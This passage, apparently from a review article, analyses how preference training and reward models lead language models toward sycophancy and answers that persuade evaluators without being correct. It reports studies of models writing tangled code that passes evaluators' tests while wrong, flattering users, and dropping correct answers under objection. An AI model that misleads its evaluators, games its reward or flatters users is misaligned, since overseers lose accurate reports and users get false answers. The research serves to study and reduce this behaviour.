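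The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, usually three to five, and the wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's, while the old model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

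### Training on correctness itself

To test whether faulty training code or limits in the models' ability could explain the earlier results, Wen and colleagues ran the same pipeline with true correctness as the reward. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the 250 questions in each task. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On QuALITY the arguments were generally unconvincing, because training had not rewarded them, and evaluators often chose "unsure". On APPS evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

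The control rules out a broken training method and shows that these base policies could improve when the reward was right. It can't show what was wrong with the other rewards, because rewarding true correctness removes both the evaluators' tastes and the reward model's errors. A reward model fitted to 8,525 judgements may just have had too little data.

The APPS reward has no estimation error because it wasn't fitted to data. Its weakness is that two easy tests measure a program only coarsely, whatever evaluators prefer. The approval figures link this weakness to evaluators, because people who wrote their own tests, which were not used in training, were also fooled more often. There would be no particular reason for an arbitrary flaw in the reward to affect their judgments too.

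### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the code and found that the policy received only about the first 500 tokens of each story during training on QuALITY. For 86% to 89% of the examples, GPT-4o judged that the shortened text didn't contain enough to settle the question. The reward models received a question, two options and an argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

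A policy in that position can do little except guess and argue well. In the rerun, trained policies each settled on one letter and gave it about 98% of the time, whichever letter it was. The learned reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. To do this, they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the stories, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the texts again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was the sole cause of the reward hacking.

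The rerun doesn't overturn the human results. Chandna and colleagues recruited no evaluators, and the original evaluators, who had the passage, still approved more wrong answers after training. The rerun does change the explanation for why correctness stayed flat. The policy couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on most questions, so training could select for little except persuasiveness. With the stories restored, training with a reward model based on human preferences raised accuracy by more than 20 points, so evaluators' tastes didn't prevent improvement.

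The finding also makes the control, the run on true correctness, harder to interpret. If that run used the same shortened stories, its improvement on QuALITY must have come from the minority of questions that were answerable or from clues in the answer options.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as a deliberate model of flawed supervision. They argue that people with a few minutes can't check a long article, and that training libraries commonly truncate texts. The first argument partly justifies the set-up for the reward model, though Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the earlier work that the set-up imitates had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. It doesn't justify the set-up for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document will let the model read it.

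The programming result is more robust. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming task, or the task-specific reward experiment on QuALITY, with the faults corrected.

### Reading the three scores together

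With learned reward, approval and correctness measured on the same answers, the pattern suggests where to look:

| Learned reward | Human approval | Correctness | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | What evaluators favour |
| Rises | Flat | Flat or falling | Errors in the reward model |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | A limit elsewhere, such as rewards that barely differ or a base policy with no better answers |

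Approval has to come from evaluators working under the same conditions as the people who labelled the data. If the labellers had one minute and the testers have an hour, approval might stay flat only because the testers caught what the labellers missed. Wen and colleagues did not match these conditions, because neither the Chatbot Arena users nor the untimed judges worked under the three-minute limit. The trained model still persuaded a new group, which suggests that the groups share a weakness.

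For the first row, a developer also needs the false positive rate, to rule out the possibility that approval rose because right answers were explained better. The first row explains only why approval rose, as the QuALITY results show. Correctness may be flat for a separate reason, which a developer can find by training on true correctness or by giving the policy information it lacked.

### Newer studies

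*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of missing information by always giving a shopping chatbot the full table of product features, which the customer could not see. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the preference labels. It judged each conversation as soon as it ended for one version of the chatbot, and only after receiving some information about how the purchase had turned out for the other.

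Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions to look for a product with a required feature. Both versions were based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying one with it scored up to 1, depending on price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
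| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially liked both chatbots equally, but those who used the first one would on average have done better to buy nothing. Both versions used the same training method and only the evaluator's information differed, which suggests that the problem lies in what the evaluator knew. The comparison is close to testing what would happen if better-informed evaluators produced the same number of labels. However, the human test had no untrained chatbot for comparison. The simulated runs did follow the model through training on immediate feedback, and they showed satisfaction rising while utility fell.

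*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%. Four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and statements that are true but deceptive, also became more frequent in a marketplace test. The paper counts misleading language instead of wrong answers, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate.

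The largest study with stronger models selected replies for persuasiveness, which is related to approval but isn't the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They fitted a reward model to changes in people's opinions and used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, a form of best-of-N. With Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

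The errors look more like a by-product than the cause of the persuasion. Selection favoured replies that contained more factual claims, and when the researchers told a model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell but it persuaded no better. In the leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4.5, selection added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' candidate replies may have been too alike for selection to make much difference. If so, the narrow spread of rewards would have limited how much selection could increase persuasion, which is a form of pleasing people.

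Studies since 2024 have again found a gap between what people approve and what is true, though in narrower settings and with a smaller effect in the largest study. None of them repeats the full comparison of human approval and checked correctness, before and after preference training, on a current frontier model. They also don't vary evaluation time, so we don't know whether the gap would close if evaluators had an hour with a program instead of ten minutes.

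### Evaluators with AI help

An AI assistant meant to help evaluators can also introduce errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checking factual claims were shown an assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning. When the assistant was wrong, they did worse than unaided raters. Showing raters two contrasting outputs, as in a debate, seemed to prevent this, but it didn't help them when the assistant was right, so they may have ignored the assistant.

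*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. The better of two forms of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. If the assistant tends to make the same mistakes as the trained model, its help will be weakest on false positives.

The model's own explanation can also sway a judge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to entrance-exam problems that few of the graduates could solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The rates below at which people accepted wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and recall that the paper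 reports.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but the figures only partly support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 2, and people were as accurate overall with it as with two-sided arguments. Each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. Still, the two-sided format was the only one that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. The study tested one model at one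 point in its training, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn through preference training to exploit the explanations that people find convincing.

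## Audits of preference data and reward models

Wen and colleagues had to train a model before they could see that evaluators approved more of its wrong answers. Before training a policy, developers can look for a cause in the preference labels and the reward model. They can compare answers of equal quality that differ in one feature, such as length or agreement with the user, and measure which ones the evaluators chose or the reward model scored higher. If either consistently favors a feature, training may lead the policy to produce more of it.

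The difficulty in these audits is holding answer quality fixed. Researchers have adjusted for quality statistically, written pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, and kept a text identical while changing the user's stated opinion of it.

### What the labels favour

Sharma and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with the HH-RLHF dataset. They drew 15,000 pairs of replies from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1, 0 or −1, depending on which reply, if either, had more of it. They then fitted

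P(first reply preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where the weight α shows how much a feature raises a reply's chances if the other 22 are equal.

The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in data it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

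Optimisation magnifies even a six-point advantage. A reply that wins 56% of the time has a reward 0.24 higher than its rival's. If 30% of the base model's answers agreed with a false belief and all of them had that advantage, the exponential tilt would raise their share to 41% at β = 2 and to 83% at β = 10.

That calculation ignores truthfulness. When the user is wrong, an agreeing reply is usually the less truthful one, and if the two features had equal weights, their effects would cancel. The regression shows that agreement made a reply more likely to be preferred when the other measured features were equal. Corrections could still have won most of the time when users were wrong. The regression also relies on GPT-4's descriptions of the replies. If agreeing replies were better in some way that the 23 features missed, the regression would wrongly attribute that advantage to agreement.

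### One reward model, mixed effects

Sharma and colleagues also studied the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, its 2023 assistant. Anthropic had trained this preference model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief, repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem, and giving kinder feedback on a text because the user liked it.

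Best-of-N with up to 32 draws reduced the first two kinds, which include repeated mistakes. But repeated mistakes and biased feedback both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model. The two methods started from different models, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts, so the covariance between agreement and reward could easily have differed. An audit of a reward model is valid only for the answers and prompts that the auditors used.

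The researchers then gave the preference model an extra opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful replies. With this exchange, the model selected less sycophantic answers than it did without it. The model could evidently detect some sycophantic replies, but scored them too highly when the exchange was absent.

For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against two corrections, one with an explanation of the mistake and one without. The persuasive reply was the one that an earlier preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. It beat the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to the explained correction, but still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% must therefore be due to the missing explanation, so an audit that compares polished agreement with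 curt corrections will exaggerate the reward for agreeing. Crowdworkers who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The same material roughly separates the sycophancy caused by the reward from that caused by the base policy. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and selected the best one. Selecting with the Claude 2 preference model gave a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. Selecting with an ideal judge, which always ranks truthful replies first, still gave one about 25% of the time, because the model had produced no truthful replies in those cases. No reward could have fixed those cases, so the preference model accounts for the remaining 50 or so percentage points.

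### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward tilt for each prompt. They used trivia and general-knowledge questions in which the user either added a wrong guess or challenged the assistant's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

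On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, so the tilt was positive. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

The sign of the tilt also predicted whether best-of-N would raise or lower sycophancy in another model. That model was not instructed to agree or correct, so the direction of the tilt measured on instructed answers also held for more natural ones.

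The size of the tilt is less trustworthy, because Shapira and colleagues did not control for differences in length or sentiment between the two groups of answers. Scoring ordinary answers and then sorting them by whether they agree with the user would avoid this problem, but if the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, an auditor needs about 6,400 answers to collect 64 that agree. With 64 answers in each group, the standard error is about 0.18 times the spread of scores within a group, so a slight tilt can easily be measured with the wrong sign. Some prompts also don't contain a false belief. In one example from the paper, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

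The share of prompts with a positive tilt doesn't predict the overall change in sycophancy, because it ignores the size of the tilts and because a balanced set of 64 and 64 doesn't show how often the base policy agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues report that a version of their test model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original across all prompts. But that version was a ready-made public model, so nobody can trace its behaviour to the three reward models in the audit.

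### Identical text, opposite opinions

Rewriting an answer nearly always changes more than one thing about it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, avoid this by leaving the text alone. They adapted the feedback test of Sharma and colleagues, in which a user shows the model a poem, an argument or a solution to a mathematics problem and says that they like or dislike it. The model rates the text from one to five, and

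framing gap = average rating when the user approves − average rating when the user disapproves.

The text is the same in both cases, so its quality can't explain a gap in ratings. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether approval raises ratings or disapproval lowers them. Sharma and colleagues also included a neutral request, and found that assistants shifted their feedback in both directions.

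The framing gap measures a model's behaviour, so Gaebler and colleagues needed a separate way to test whether a reward encourages that behaviour. They broke Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of answers on every criterion used and ranked the same answers with the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the rankings to find what each model had rewarded. An answer can agree with the user without being sycophantic, so the grader scored sycophancy by comparing the answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

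The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it, so written principles don't guarantee unbiased AI labels. But the 89 criteria overlap, so the sign of one criterion's weight can depend on which other criteria are in the formula.

Gaebler and colleagues then changed the reward's weight on sycophancy and trained models with the changed reward. For each prompt, they fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest reward, keeping the prompts, candidate answers and training method fixed. A heavier penalty on sycophancy narrowed the framing gap in all three models, including on arguments, which they had kept out of training. This is evidence, which an audit alone can't provide, that such an incentive can change behaviour. It also shows that a reward can look sound while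 the behaviour persists. The fitted reward for GPT-OSS already penalised sycophancy, but a framing gap remained, which the heavier penalty narrowed.

### Length, confidence and style

Reward models may also overvalue features other than agreement. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models with controlled edits. One ranked first at the time on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a standard accuracy test for reward models, and three others were close behind. The fifth was DeBERTa, an older model.

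One test for length bias used school mathematics problems. It compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, about 180 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one, about 480 words. Padding doesn't make a correct solution wrong, so a reward model should choose the correct solution equally often in either form. DeBERTa chose it more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected. An auditor who checks only for a bias towards long answers would miss this problem.

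To test how reward models treat confidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A reward model that can identify the correct answer may reasonably score it higher without the hedge, but it should still score the hedged version above a wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, which rewards a policy for sounding sure when it is wrong.

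They also tested questions in which the user suggested an answer. The table includes only questions that the reward model got right when the user did not suggest an answer.

| Reward model | Favours the user's answer when it is wrong | Favours the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
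| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model favors the user's suggestion in both columns, as expected from a bias towards agreement. DeBERTa's scores look more like instability. A correct suggestion from the user should only have helped, but DeBERTa then got wrong 40% of the answers it had previously ranked correctly. Some of its 63% may also come from the extra sentence disturbing its scores.

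Style is harder to isolate with edits, so Fein and colleagues used correlations. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing, relative to nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. A policy could gain reward by imitating the phrasing of a favoured model without giving better answers.

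Developers can find a real bias in a reward model and still be mistaken in blaming it for most of the wrong answers. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that corresponded to length, removed it, and used the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

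### Whether the labels or the reward model carry the tilt

When a reward model favours agreement, the evaluators may have favoured it too, or the reward model may have added the preference itself. To separate these, an auditor can compare raw labels with reward scores on the same pairs. The pairs should each contain an agreeing answer y₁ and a correction y₀ of similar style, and the reward model should not have trained on them. Two figures are needed:

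observed share = fraction of pairs in which evaluators chose y₁

predicted share = average of σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)) over the same pairs.

If a reward model represents its evaluators well, its predicted share will be close to the observed share. Suppose it predicts that evaluators will choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If they did choose it 62% of the time, the model matches their preference, and training on more labels from the same people would preserve the tilt toward agreement. If they chose it 50% of the time, the model has introduced a preference that they don't have. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the observed share is accurate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to distinguish these cases. Existing datasets seldom contain that many suitable pairs, so the auditor will usually have to collect new labels under the original conditions.

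*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions with two answers each. A language model produced the first answer by rewriting an existing one to exaggerate the feature, and the second by rewriting the first to tone the feature down, so that both had the marks of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it. All four models had trained on the same preference dataset, and the researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from that dataset.

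On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of a feature (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The cause differed by feature. When only one of two answers in the training data used a list, evaluators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The new judges liked lists even more, and the reward models chose them 89.5% of the time, so this preference began with people. Jargon had only a slight advantage in the training data (54.4%), and the new judges liked it less than that, but the reward models favoured it strongly, so they had amplified a weak pattern in the labels. For agreement, people and the reward models both chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, but the general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges, such as GPT-4o, chose it 75% to 85% of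 the time. Developers who replace human labels with AI ones may therefore introduce a bias that their human evaluators lacked.

These comparisons have weaknesses. The new judges were not the people who had labelled the training data, and the questions about agreement concerned opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so the user held no false belief that could be checked. Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of pairs. That figure overstates the bias, because a reward model and a group of people who each chose the flattering answer at random half the time would disagree on 50% of pairs, even though neither favoured flattery.

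Comparing reward models fitted to identical labels is a cleaner test, because the labels can't explain any difference between them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models to the same comparisons with the same settings, starting from either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. They used each reward model to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and friendship higher. The starting models differed in the same way before training on any preference data.

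More labels reduced the difference, and it largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons, as expected if scarce data caused it. But both families still differed from a third, Qwen, after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models still differed after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve features of the starting model. Giving one-word answers about values is very different from endorsing a false belief, so the figure of 100,000 may not apply to sycophancy. The three Skywork models in the table do suggest that the starting model affects sycophancy too. They share a training pipeline but started from different models, and they sided with mistaken users at rates from 24% to 43%.

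### What accuracy benchmarks miss

Most developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of test prompts on which it gives the best answer the highest score. A model can have high average accuracy and still have a harmful bias. If the user holds a false belief in 5% of the test prompts, a reward model that always favors answers agreeing with the user loses at most five points of accuracy. That is about the gap between first and fifth place on RewardBench 2, according to Fein and colleagues. When they reduced biases in their five reward models by removing the directions for length, hedging and answer position, average accuracy on this benchmark did not rise, but went from 70.1% to 69.3%.

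AI judges with similar benchmark scores can also lead to very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training the same eight-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. With RRM-32B, the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

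*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder case. Benchmark scores were a fair guide to reward models overall, but a higher-scoring one didn't always produce a better policy. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. Scores on coding tests differed by less than 1%.

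Reward model benchmarks are a better guide to best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* found that its scores were a strong signal of how well a reward model would select among sampled answers, though it describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on their order.

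Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, likewise criticises benchmarks for ignoring whether the size of a score is meaningful. He cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the trained policy's performance better than the average result does. A reward model that sides with every mistaken user would score poorly on that measure, provided the benchmark reports those prompts separately.

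A benchmark may also predict policy quality better if it resembles the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. It reports that its scores correlate much more closely with the quality of the resulting policies than other benchmarks' scores do, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

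## Comparing models before and after each training stage

A model may already have been sycophantic before preference training, so finding a bias in the reward model isn't enough to show that this training caused the sycophancy. Researchers have to measure the behaviour just before and just after preference training. Most companies release only the finished model, so this work depends on a few open projects, such as the OLMo and Tülu models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. The usual stages are pretraining on ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training with DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

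Researchers usually call the pretrained checkpoint the "base model", but the base policy in the tilt formula is normally the SFT checkpoint. If the released model shows a behaviour that the pretrained model doesn't, comparing only those two checkpoints can't rule out SFT as the source.

### Firmness, push and flip

Most studies count how often a model drops a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Yao and colleagues point out that this count depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and the model's initial confidence.

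They separated the two in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each consisting of a pretrained model and its descendants. All the models in the main experiments had seven or eight billion parameters. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects; ARC-Challenge, on school science; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; and a set that Sharma and colleagues had used. The model saw each question once by itself and once after a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Each time the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters, written p₀ without the claim and p with it. They then calculated

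firmness = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(claimed answer)

push = firmness − [log p(own answer) − log p(claimed answer)],

where "own answer" is the model's answer without the claim. Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer, and push is how much of that lead the claim removes. A flip occurs when the claimed answer becomes the model's first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness.

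Suppose two models both answer a two-option question correctly, one with 70% probability and the other with 98%. Their firmness, the log-odds of the correct answer, is log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. The user then claims that the other option is right, which lowers the log-odds by 2 in both models (a push of 2). The first model's log-odds fall to −1.15, so the probability of the correct answer drops to 24% and the model flips. The second model's log-odds fall to 1.89, or 87%, so it keeps its answer. Counting flips would make the second model look resistant, although the claim shifted the log-odds equally in both.

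Post-training (everything after pretraining) made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the datasets and by up to 17 on TruthfulQA. The firmer released models therefore flipped less often than their pretrained versions, even though the push was no smaller. Their larger leads also make their wrong answers harder to correct. To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues took the questions each model had answered correctly, sorted them into five equal groups by firmness, and compared checkpoints at similar levels of firmness.

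### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's statement usually influenced them more than one from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons between speakers and wordings and checked whether each came out the same way before and after post-training. It did in 196 of 200 cases across the five lineages and four datasets.

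Much of this apparent early deference is a response to an option merely being mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no claim about which answer is correct, but it pushed models towards B by at least half as much as the professor's statement did. In pretrained models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention. By release, this added effect had grown to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but had stayed roughly the same in the models descended from Llama 3.1.

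The result was different in conversation. After the model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without offering a reason or another answer. The pretrained OLMo-2 could not be tested because it stopped answering with a letter. The other three pretrained models gave up at most 20% of their answers at every level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more of its least firm ones. Released models typically gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

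The stage responsible differed between model families. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often and DPO then reduced the problem, so anyone who compared only the pretrained and released models might have wrongly blamed preference training. OLMo-2 gave way more often after DPO than after SFT, and more often still after the final stage.

Models flipped much more often when the objection named a wrong answer. In post-trained models, "I think the answer is B" flipped 12% to 52% of correct answers when it came before the question, but 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. In most of these models, firmness did little to prevent flips. OLMo-2 flipped on all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. Pretrained models flipped too, with Llama 3.1 doing so about half the time however firm its answer had been. Only the bare objection clearly separates pretrained models from their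 post-trained versions.

### A rise in sycophancy from neutral data

The strongest evidence against DPO comes from OLMo 3, a later model with seven billion parameters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested its checkpoints on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, none of which named another answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final stage.

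The preference data didn't appear to teach this. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 comparisons had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 comparisons, and in those the chosen and rejected answers both did what the user had asked. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the search with a language model as judge. It labelled less than 1% of the data sycophantic, and more of the sycophantic answers were rejected than chosen.

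Blank and colleagues trace the rise in sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers. About half of the comparisons were built with delta learning, which uses no evaluator. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model usually does better. For most of the other comparisons, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. DPO on the delta-learning half alone increased sycophancy more than DPO on the full dataset, while DPO on the half judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

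The mathematics of DPO suggests why the pair of teachers matters. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher give to answer y. If a pair contains one answer from each, Bayes' rule gives

P(y₁ is the chosen answer) = σ( log[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] − log[p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)] ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward r(y) = log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. The student therefore learns to do more of whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected one, even if neither does it often. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues summarise this difference as log(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the chosen and rejected teachers give in to objections. The chosen teacher, Qwen3-32B, gives in 13.6% of the time and the rejected teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% of the time, so the ratio is about 22.5 and its log is 3.1.

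A student can become more sycophantic than either teacher. If the tilt formula applied directly to conversations with an objection, it would multiply the student's odds of giving in by r^β, where r is the ratio of the teachers' odds, about 26. At β = 1/3, a student that initially gave in 12.5% of the time would do so about 30% of the time, more than twice the rate of Qwen3-32B.

To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint with different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variance in the students' sycophancy. The table shows six of the pairs.

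| Teacher of chosen answers (rate of giving in) | Teacher of rejected answers (rate of giving in) | Student after DPO, from 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

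Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the size of the teachers might explain the pattern instead. The OLMo-2 pairs are evidence against that, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and the student still moved as the log-ratio predicts. The last two rows are evidence for it, because Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet the student that learned to prefer its answers became twice as sycophantic as before. Some difference between larger and smaller models other than sycophancy probably contributes.

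Reversing the labels (second row) produced the most striking result, but it didn't solve the problem. That student's accuracy on the full MMLU test was 39%, down from 56% for the SFT checkpoint, partly because some wordy replies reached the length limit before giving a letter. The student also still gave in to 82% of objections that named a wrong answer.

Tülu 3 provides a cleaner comparison. In its original DPO stage, a GPT judge picked answers from many models, and the rate of giving in fell from 11% to 7%. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint again on the same prompts, but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The rate rose from 11% to 27%.

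Six other objectives that learn from both good and bad examples (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO) have the same problem as DPO. They raised the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint's rate to between 32% and 45%, though the top figure is the least reliable because nearly half of that model's second replies contained no readable letter. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the chosen answers and ignore the rejected ones raised the rate only to 21%, so much of the effect depends on the contrast between the two teachers.

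### Why filtering failed

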